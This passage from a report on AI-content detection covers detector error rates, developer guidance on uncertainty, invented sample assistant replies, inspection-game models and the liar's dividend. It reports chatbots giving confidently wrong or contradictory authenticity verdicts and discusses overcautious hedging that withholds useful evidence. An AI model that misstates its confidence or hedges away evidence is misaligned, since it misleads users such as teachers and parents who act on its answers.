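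Hoes and colleagues (2024) found a similar drawback in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. They tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones.

An assistant may do the same if it answers every question about a photograph with a paragraph on how convincing deepfakes have become. It is safer to tell the user what is known about the particular photograph.

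### What developers tell their models about uncertainty

Most of the published guidance for assistants is about uncertainty in general. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told its models to express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a wrong answer could do serious harm. It ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst:

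1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

One of its examples resembles an authenticity question. A user uploads a blurry picture of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should explain that it can't read the label and ask for the drug's name. Guessing "ibuprofen" breaks the rules, and so does replying only "I can't answer that."

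The same version told models not to put a number on their uncertainty unless someone asked for one. This is a good rule for confidence figures that a model makes up as it answers, since they are often badly calibrated, but it is less suitable for error rates from a test. A teacher who doesn't know that about one flag in six is wrong may not think to ask, and the number could well change what the teacher does next.

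OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced in October 2026 a version reorganized around five values. One is honesty, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

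Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new version that is useful for authenticity questions. According to the passage, the model can point out consequences a user has overlooked, such as later regretting an angry email, but the decision stays with the user. An email accusing a student of cheating is a good example of one the user might regret.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also covers uncertainty in general. Under it, Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and adding needless warnings and disclaimers is a fault.

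### What developers tell users about authenticity

Advice about authenticity itself is mostly on help pages, and some of it is out of date. OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* says that AI detectors do not work "in our experience". One reason it gives is that a detector OpenAI tried to train labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. It also tells teachers that ChatGPT's answers about who wrote an essay are "random and have no basis in fact".

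The help page is right that ChatGPT can't remember whether it wrote a particular student's essay, but "random" is too strong for a judgment based on the text, at least with the newest models. A teacher who believes the page will ignore good evidence, and one who discovers that it is wrong about current models may also ignore its sound advice, such as asking students to share their ChatGPT conversations. Those conversations show how students used the tool, and checking them doesn't depend on a detector.

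Companies that sell detectors, such as Turnitin, mostly warn users against acting on a score alone. OpenAI gives similar advice about a classifier that helps approved organizations find child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the classifier's scores can help trained reviewers decide what to look at first but do not replace their judgment.

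This is good advice, but it doesn't cover what a user should do next. The following replies are meant to cover that for three different users. They are invented and untested.

### A teacher with an essay

A teacher pastes in a student's essay and asks whether AI wrote it. Suppose the assistant's developer has tested it on similar essays and found the same error rates as for the running detector. A poor reply would be:

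> Yes, this essay is very likely AI-generated (98%). Its even tone, tidy paragraphs and lack of personal detail are typical of ChatGPT. However, AI detection is not perfect.

A better one would be:

> The wording of this essay looks like AI writing to me, but I can't tell from the text who wrote it, or whether the student only used a tool that you allow. In tests on similar essays, I flagged 90 out of 100 that AI had written and 1 out of 100 that students had written. If 50 out of every 1,000 essays at your school are AI-written, I would flag about 55, and students would have written about 10 of those. If AI use is rarer, a larger share of my flags would be wrong. I wouldn't accuse the student or lower the grade over this, because a false accusation could do them lasting harm and you lose little by checking first. I would check whether the references exist, then ask the student for notes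 or drafts and how they chose the main example. Did you pick this essay because something about it already looked wrong?

The poor reply gives a percentage without explaining where it comes from, and its list of features mostly repeats the verdict. Its caveat is true but doesn't help the teacher decide anything. The better reply warns against accusing the student, the action most likely to do harm. The question at the end matters because the right base rate depends on how the teacher chose the essay.

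Most assistants have no error rates measured on essays like the teacher's, and they shouldn't invent any. An assistant without those rates should decline to give a verdict, under the rule for abstaining. The middle paragraph could then read: "I don't know how often I wrongly flag essays like this one, so please don't treat my impression as a result." The advice about references and drafts stays the same.

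If the teacher begins with "I'm sure this is AI", the assistant may agree just because the teacher sounds certain. The 2025 Model Spec warned against this. OpenAI wanted the factual part of an answer to stay the same however the user phrased the question.

### A user with dramatic war footage

During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, hundreds of people asked Grok whether an AI-generated video of a bombed-out airport was real. Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025) quotes one reply that the video "likely shows real damage" and another that it was "likely not authentic". Both replies used "likely", so readers couldn't use the hedge to choose between them.

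The opposite error also occurred. The same month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted a real photograph of National Guard members sleeping on a floor. Some people submitted it to ChatGPT, which told them it was fake, and accusations against Newsom spread online. A team led by the forensics researcher Hany Farid later authenticated the picture.

Suppose a user uploads a clip of an explosion at an airport and asks whether it is real. A poor reply would be:

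> This video appears to be authentic. Several major outlets have reported strikes in the area, and the smoke and debris look realistic.

Calling it a fake because no outlet has published it yet would be equally poor. A better reply would be:

> I can't tell whether this clip is real. The smoke and shadows look natural to me, but AI-generated video can look like that too. I found news reports of strikes near this city, but they don't include this footage, so they don't confirm it. Fake clips, old clips and genuine new ones all spread quickly during a war, and I don't know how common each kind is, so I wouldn't assume this one is real or fake. I'd avoid sharing it as real or telling people it's fake for now. A fake could frighten people into a dangerous decision, and calling a real attack fake helps anyone who wants to deny it. You could search for the earliest copy of the clip and compare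 the buildings with other pictures of the airport. A news organization may also have confirmed where and when it was filmed. If you are near the airport, it's safest to follow official safety advice now, whatever the clip turns out to show.

Here the warning has to cover both errors, because the user could do harm by spreading a fake or by dismissing a real attack. It also separates sharing the clip, which can wait until someone has verified it, from taking shelter, which can't.

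An assistant can help with the next step even if it can't judge the clip. Farid told NPR, in the article Michigan Public carried, that chatbots are good at recognizing things like the style of buildings and the types of cars in a place. That can help test a claimed location, but the user should check the chatbot's suggestion against a map or other pictures. When NPR's reporters showed ChatGPT and Gemini an old war image, both correctly said it wasn't from the current conflict but linked it to the wrong military operation.

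If the assistant finds strong evidence, it should start with that. For example, if an identical clip appeared two years earlier, the video can't show today's attack, and a paragraph about uncertainty would only make that answer harder to find.

### A parent with a voice message

A parent uploads a voice message in which their daughter, crying, asks for $3,000 within the hour. The money is to go to an account the parent doesn't recognize. The parent asks whether the voice is really hers. A poor reply would be:

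> The recording has natural breathing and emotion, and I found no signs of AI generation. It is probably your daughter, although I can't be completely certain.

A better one would be:

> Don't send any money yet. Call your daughter on the number you already have for her, not one from the message. I didn't notice anything artificial in the recording, but a good copy of her voice could sound just like this, so please don't take that as reassurance. I don't know what share of messages like this are scams. Even if it were only one in twenty, you should still call, because a call takes a few minutes and money sent to a scammer could be gone for good. If she doesn't answer, call someone who is likely to be with her. If you think she may be in danger, call the police. If you have already sent money, call your bank now.

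The poor reply may describe the recording accurately, but it encourages the more harmful mistake. Its caveat comes after "It is probably your daughter", and a frightened parent may have stopped reading by then. The better reply puts the action first because the action is the same at any plausible base rate, as with the suspicious phone call discussed earlier. It leaves out error rates for the same reason.

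### Whether anyone reads the caveat

Critics can object that people ignore such warnings, as the Australian Catholic University apparently did with Turnitin's. Users have had little practice reading caveats about detection from chat assistants, since ChatGPT mentioned its limits in only 2.5% of NewsGuard's tests. But if caveats became more frequent, users might skip them as easily as they skip a website's terms and conditions.

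The objection is strongest against standard caveats. If an assistant ends every reply with "AI detection is not perfect", the sentence is as likely to follow a right verdict as a wrong one. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a reader who skips it loses no information about the item.

Developers also have a commercial reason to remove such sentences. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to one of its chat models that cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and other phrasing that interrupts a conversation, in response to user feedback. In August 2026, the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec. The two changes are compatible if the model keeps only the caveats that make a difference to the user.

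A warning should name the action it is meant to prevent. "Don't lower the grade because of this" is harder to misunderstand than "use with caution", and it gives the teacher a specific instruction to follow or reject. The experiment on lie detection suggests that naming the action is worth trying, because the people who had asked for a prediction acted on it most readily.

Wording alone probably can't prevent misuse. A school can build the warning into its procedure by requiring a second kind of evidence before anyone can file a charge. Teachers who skip the warning at the end of a chatbot's reply will still have to provide that evidence on the form.

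### When hedging hides useful evidence

An assistant can also be too cautious. When this report's example detector flags an essay, the chance that the essay is AI-made is 48% at a base rate of 1% and 99% at a base rate of 50%. If the assistant says "It might be AI, but I can't be sure" in both cases, a teacher can't tell which essay deserves more attention.

The 2025 Model Spec reflects this cost by ranking a confident right answer above a hedged right one. It also ranks a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. Hedging therefore appeals to a cautious developer because it avoids the worst outcome, but an assistant that hedges every answer also gives up the best one.

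In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The model should pass on what reports suggest and add that neither company has confirmed it. Replying only that "it's hard to say" is a violation because it withholds the reports. Similarly, an assistant that finds a watermark in a picture should say so plainly. It can then explain that the mark may mean someone used AI to edit a real photograph.

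Michigan Public's article about NPR's test of chatbots on war images notes that Claude said it couldn't authenticate the content either way. That is better than a wrong verdict, but a user who gets only that answer may turn to another chatbot that will guess. The reply should therefore also explain what the user can check.

Developers can test how much caution a reply needs. They could show teachers flagged essays of known origin, some written by students and some by AI, with different versions of the reply, and ask what each teacher would do next. A good version would lead few teachers to accuse honest students but most to look further into the AI-written essays. Counting only false accusations would favor a reply so vague that teachers ignored it.

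## How people respond to being judged by detectors

Students who know that their school uses a detector may stop using AI, which lowers the base rate, or keep using it and disguise the result, which lowers the detector's sensitivity. Honest students may also change how they write, which can alter the false-positive rate. The error rates and base rates that a school measured before anyone reacted may therefore soon be wrong.

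### A game between a writer and a school

An *inspection game* models someone tempted to break a rule and an inspector who tries to catch them. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to arms-control problems of the 1960s. The version closest to AI detection comes from sport. *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring* (Kirstein, 2009) assumes a doping test that is free but produces both false positives and false negatives, and an enforcer who wants to punish only the guilty.

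A student chooses whether to use forbidden AI help, and the school chooses how often to punish a flag. If the school acts only on flags, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If it punished every flag and the penalty was heavy, nobody would cheat. Every flag would then be false, so a fair-minded school would stop punishing flags, and students would have reason to cheat again. The game settles into what game theorists call a *mixed equilibrium*, where students cheat some of the time, the school punishes some of the flags, and neither side can gain by changing how often it does so.

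Let b be the benefit of cheating, D the harm that a punishment does to the writer, and x the share of flags that the school punishes. As before, s is the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. A cheat gains b but expects to lose s × x × D, while an honest writer expects to lose f × x × D. The two choices are equally good when

x = b / [(s − f) × D]

The school is undecided about a flag when the odds that the essay is AI-made exactly equal the odds it requires, R. If a share p of writers cheat, this means

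p / (1 − p) × s / f = R

and so

p / (1 − p) = R × f / s

The school in the earlier examples requires odds of 20 to 1. With the running detector, the odds of cheating are 20 × 0.01 / 0.90, or 0.22, so about 18% of writers cheat. If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, about 2% would. Here are both cases per 10,000 essays, for a punishment ten times as bad for the writer as cheating is good:

| | 1% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate |
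|---|---|---|
| AI-made essays | 1,818 | 217 |
| Correct flags | 1,636 | 196 |
| False flags | 82 | 10 |
| Flags that are right | 95% | 95% |
| Share of flags punished | 11% | 11% |
| Honest writers punished | 9 | 1 |

The better detector reduces both cheating and wrongful punishment, but its flags are right exactly as often as the weaker detector's. Its greater accuracy makes each flag stronger evidence, but writers respond by cheating less, and the lower base rate cancels the gain. A school that compared the two detectors by how often their flags are right would see no difference.

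Heavier penalties don't reduce cheating in this equilibrium. If the school doubles the penalty D, it needs to punish half as many flags to keep writers undecided, and the share who cheat stays the same. Greater concern about false accusations increases cheating. A school that required odds of 100 to 1 would have about 53% of its writers using AI.

Kirstein also finds two worse equilibria. In the "tyrannic" one, everybody cheats and the enforcer punishes everybody, whatever the test result. In the "draconian" one, the enforcer punishes every writer who is flagged and some who pass. With the detector from the running example and the same required odds, 99.5% of writers would then cheat. Both equilibria can persist because honesty does little to protect a writer from an enforcer who already assumes guilt. A teacher convinced that the whole class uses AI could push students toward these outcomes.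 Kirstein (2014), in *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Enforcement*, recommends designing the rules to avoid both.

### What the model assumes

Even if a school punishes every flag, the detector in the running example deters a writer only if the penalty D is more than about 1.1 times b. Most schools can impose a penalty that large, but the penalty needed rises steeply if writers learn to evade the detector.

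The formula also assumes that writers know roughly how good the detector is. Students who overestimate it will cheat less than the formula predicts. Students who can run the same software at home can keep revising an AI essay until it passes.

The least realistic assumption is that all writers are alike. If 85% of students would never cheat, then even when all the others do, the odds that a flagged student cheated are only about 16 to 1. That is too low for the school to punish anyone, so the other 15% keep cheating. If instead 30% would use AI whatever the penalty, the odds are 39 to 1, high enough for the school to punish every flagged student, which deters the other 70%. In both cases the mix of students sets the base rate, and the equilibrium formula gives the wrong answer.

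Writers also differ in how much their own prose resembles AI output, as Garland emphasizes. The students a detector wrongly flags most often have the least reason to be honest. For most students, cheating raises the chance of a flag from 1% to 90%. For a student whose honest essays are flagged half the time, it raises the chance only from 50% to 90%, so deterring that student requires a penalty more than twice as large.

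Finally, the school decides about each flag as it comes. It could instead announce a policy and stick to it, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector who has a limited number of inspections but can commit to a policy keeps the other side honest as long as any inspections remain.

With the penalty in the table, a school that committed to punishing slightly more than 11% of flagged writers would deter everyone. It would also punish about 11 writers per 10,000 essays, and it would know they were all innocent because everyone had been deterred. If one false accusation is as bad as 20 misses, the harm equals about 225 misses, compared with 1,818 in the equilibrium without commitment. Despite this large reduction, few people would accept a rule that knowingly punishes the innocent to frighten everyone else. Committing to a short conversation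 about a random sample of essays is easier to defend, because it does honest students little harm.

### When a detector increases AI use

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) reviews several "imperfect inspection games", which are game theory models that allow for false alarms and missed violations. Cheats in Kirstein's model can't do anything to look innocent, but a writer can edit a text to avoid being flagged. Jabarian and Imas expected an arms race between detectors and people trying to evade them, and left the game theory to future work.

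Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, model the writer's side in more detail. The writer decides how much of the work to give to an AI model and how much to edit the result to avoid a flag. The detector measures one feature of the text, such as stock phrases, while quality also depends on other features. The detector and the penalty are fixed, so unlike Kirstein's enforcer, the institution doesn't respond.

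They prove that introducing a detector can make some writers use AI more. In an invented example, each cliché lowers an essay's quality by one point. A writer's own essay contains two clichés. An AI draft contains six, but its arguments are three points better. Without a detector, the writer's own essay scores −2 and the draft scores 3 − 6 = −3, so the writer doesn't use AI.

Now the school adopts a detector that flags any essay containing a cliché, with a severe penalty, so the writer has to remove clichés whether or not they use AI. Suppose the effort is worth five points for the writer's own essay and seven for the AI draft, since most of the work is rereading. The writer's own essay is now worth −5 and the AI draft is worth 3 − 7 = −4. The detector has removed the writer's main reason for not using AI, and a higher penalty would not restore it.

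This can't happen if editing is impossible, or if the detector reacts to something that makes writing better, such as polish. But a detector that penalizes polish gives writers a reason to add typos. Detection can lower quality even when it reduces AI use, because some writers give up help that was improving their work. The model shows that these effects are possible but doesn't measure how common they are.

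Real writing shows some signs of adaptation. Jagadeesan and colleagues sampled 3,000 computer science abstracts a month from arXiv between 2013 and 2025 and identified the words whose frequency changed most. Far more style words rose and then fell in frequency in 2022–2025 than in any of the eight earlier three-year windows they checked. Writers may have learned to avoid words that sound like AI, but newer models may also use them less. The researchers don't claim to know which explains the fall.

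### Whether warnings deter

In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot available and warned 12 of them that a detector would scan the result. The warning made no measurable difference to how much AI text they used. Both groups mostly pasted in the chatbot's answers, with average overlap scores of 0.95 for those warned and 0.98 for the rest, where 1 is an exact copy. The inspection game predicts this result because there was no penalty for being caught. However, with so few writers, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

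Plagiarism software has a better record. Tabach cites a study of medical students in which plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% after the school introduced software together with penalties. At the University of Botswana, where students received a warning about Turnitin, plagiarism fell only from 20.5% to 16.2%. These results may not carry over to AI detectors. A plagiarism report shows the copied source, so students know that a teacher can check the match and punish with confidence.

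A ban on AI in peer review at ten cancer journals had at most a brief effect. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran nearly 30,000 reviewer comments through a detector. Detections fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of 2023, after the ban, and then began to rise again. That is a fall of 26%, although the abstract describes it as more than 50%, and with counts this small it could be chance. In 2024 the detector found AI text in 4.8% of reviewer comments.

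### Disguise and its effect on misses

Evasion tools now seem able to defeat even the best commercial detectors. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas found that text rewritten with StealthGPT rarely got past Pangram's detector. But Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used a different tool, Undetectable AI, to disguise AI rewrites of 642 published abstracts, and Pangram's and GPTZero's detectors each missed at least 96% of them. The researchers didn't check whether the disguised abstracts still made scientific sense, so a careful reader might have caught some of them.

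If every AI user could cut the sensitivity of the detector in the running example from 90% to 4% in this way, a flag's likelihood ratio would fall from 90 to 4. In the inspection game, the share of writers who cheat would rise from 18% to 83%. Even this much deterrence would require a penalty at least 33 times the benefit of cheating.

A student who uses a model to polish their writing, as their school allows, could be much more likely to be flagged than one who disguises a fully AI-written essay. Before using the disguise tool, Karr and colleagues had a model improve the wording of each abstract without giving it the rest of the paper. Pangram's detector flagged 64% of the results for abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% for those from 2023–2025. GPTZero's detector flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. The prompt asked for better prose, not just corrected grammar, so these figures probably overstate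 the risk from a spelling checker.

### Who still gets flagged

People who know how to disguise AI text drop out of the flagged group, while honest writers with unlucky styles stay in it. Suppose 10% of 10,000 essays are AI-made, and the running detector catches 90% of undisguised AI essays but only 4% of disguised ones:

| AI users who disguise their essays | AI-made, flagged | Authentic, flagged | Flags that are right |
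|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| Half | 470 | 90 | 84% |
| 90% | 126 | 90 | 58% |
| All | 40 | 90 | 31% |

The detector's false-positive rate is the same in every row, so an honest student is no more likely to be flagged than before. But honest students make up a much larger share of those the school investigates. The guilty students it investigates are mostly careless or inexperienced, and some may not have known they were breaking a rule.

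The school may not notice that students are disguising AI essays. When half of the AI users do so, the share of essays flagged falls from 9.9% to 5.6%. A school that still assumed 90% sensitivity would estimate that 5% of essays were AI-made and might conclude that its policy had halved AI use. Confessions don't correct this impression, because they come from people the detector caught. To learn how well the detector catches disguised essays, the school has to disguise some AI essays with the tools its students are likely to use, then run them through the detector.

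*Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) studied Reddit communities, where students brought up detectors more often than teachers did (31.9% against 20.4%). Some students complained that AI users escape detection while people who do their own work get accused. Many who hadn't been flagged were afraid they would be. People who post about detectors are probably more worried than most, so we can't tell from the posts how common these fears are among students overall.

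### Defensive writing and abandoned detectors

Jagadeesan and colleagues note that an honest writer can respond by avoiding phrases and punctuation that people associate with AI. This may lower the false-positive rate, but it takes the writer time and doesn't improve the text. The Chinese postgraduate mentioned earlier, who paid to revise an account of original experiments, is an extreme case.

Recording drafts is a better defense, but as more honest students do it, a missing record becomes stronger evidence of AI use. Suppose 30% of AI users can produce a convincing draft history. If only 40% of honest students keep one, a missing history has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.6, or about 1.2, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. If 90% of honest students keep one, the ratio is 0.7/0.1 = 7. Keeping drafts therefore protects the students who do it but makes other honest students look guilty.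 It also gives cheats a reason to fake histories. If 80% of them could do so while 90% of honest students kept real ones, the ratio would fall to 2.

Some institutions stop using detectors, as the Australian Catholic University did in 2025. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) argues for designing assignments that produce evidence of learning, so that less depends on finding out who wrote the text. Part of its argument is outdated because it relies on the error rates of 2023 detectors. The results on disguised text support the same conclusion more strongly.

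Dropping the detector ends its false flags, but also any deterrence it provided. A school that drops it and keeps setting the same take-home essays will probably see more AI use. Supervised writing, or discussing the essay with the student, makes cheating harder without relying on a detector.

### The liar's dividend

Unlike the people under suspicion discussed so far, someone caught on a genuine recording wants it to be judged fake. Convincing fakes help such a person by making real evidence easier to dismiss, which is the liar's dividend mentioned earlier. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander who is shown a video of an unlawful order and says the voice is cloned. The claim can help the commander even if the judges eventually reject it, presumably because the prosecution has to spend time and money answering it.

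*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from calling true stories about them fake. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals through text or video. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician falsely called the story fake. The statement either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed the politician's opponents.

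Both versions of the false denial increased support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports that in one experiment, 44% of people who had only read the report said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also saw a false denial. The denials swayed even supporters of the other party. They mostly failed when people had seen video of the scandal, although blaming opponents worked in one experiment.

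Politicians who called a scandal story fake won more support than those who apologized or stayed silent. But Schiff and colleagues found only that this worked at least as well as a plain denial, so much of the benefit may come from denying the story at all. The denials also didn't consistently reduce belief in the scandal. Some people may have wanted a reason to keep supporting the politician. The result for video is reassuring but may not last, because AI video has improved greatly since the experiments.

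### How wrong "fake" verdicts help liars

When a detector wrongly flags real content as fake, a liar can present the result as independent evidence. After ChatGPT wrongly called a photograph of sleeping National Guard members fake, people used its answer against Governor Newsom, who had posted the picture. A politician caught on camera could likewise cite a false verdict to dismiss the footage.

Someone who wants to pass off a genuine clip as fake can submit it to ten detectors and publish only a result that flags it. If the detectors make independent errors and each has a 1% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one flags the clip is about 10%. At a 15% false-positive rate, it is 80%. A fake clip would almost certainly get at least one flag, so a single flag picked from ten tries has a likelihood ratio of about 10 at the lower error rate and 1.2 at the higher one. Readers who see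 only the published result can't tell how many detectors were tried.

A denial may not help people judge whether a video is fake. If guilty and innocent people both call every damaging video fake, the likelihood ratio of a denial is 1. This also hurts victims of deepfakes, because their truthful denials sound the same as everyone else's.

Fact-checks can help. In another of Schiff and colleagues' experiments, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain. A fact-checker who uses detectors should publish every result, including the passes, along with each tool's false-positive rate on similar footage. It also helps to look for evidence that a genuine victim could often supply but a liar usually couldn't, such as proof of being somewhere else when the video was supposedly filmed.
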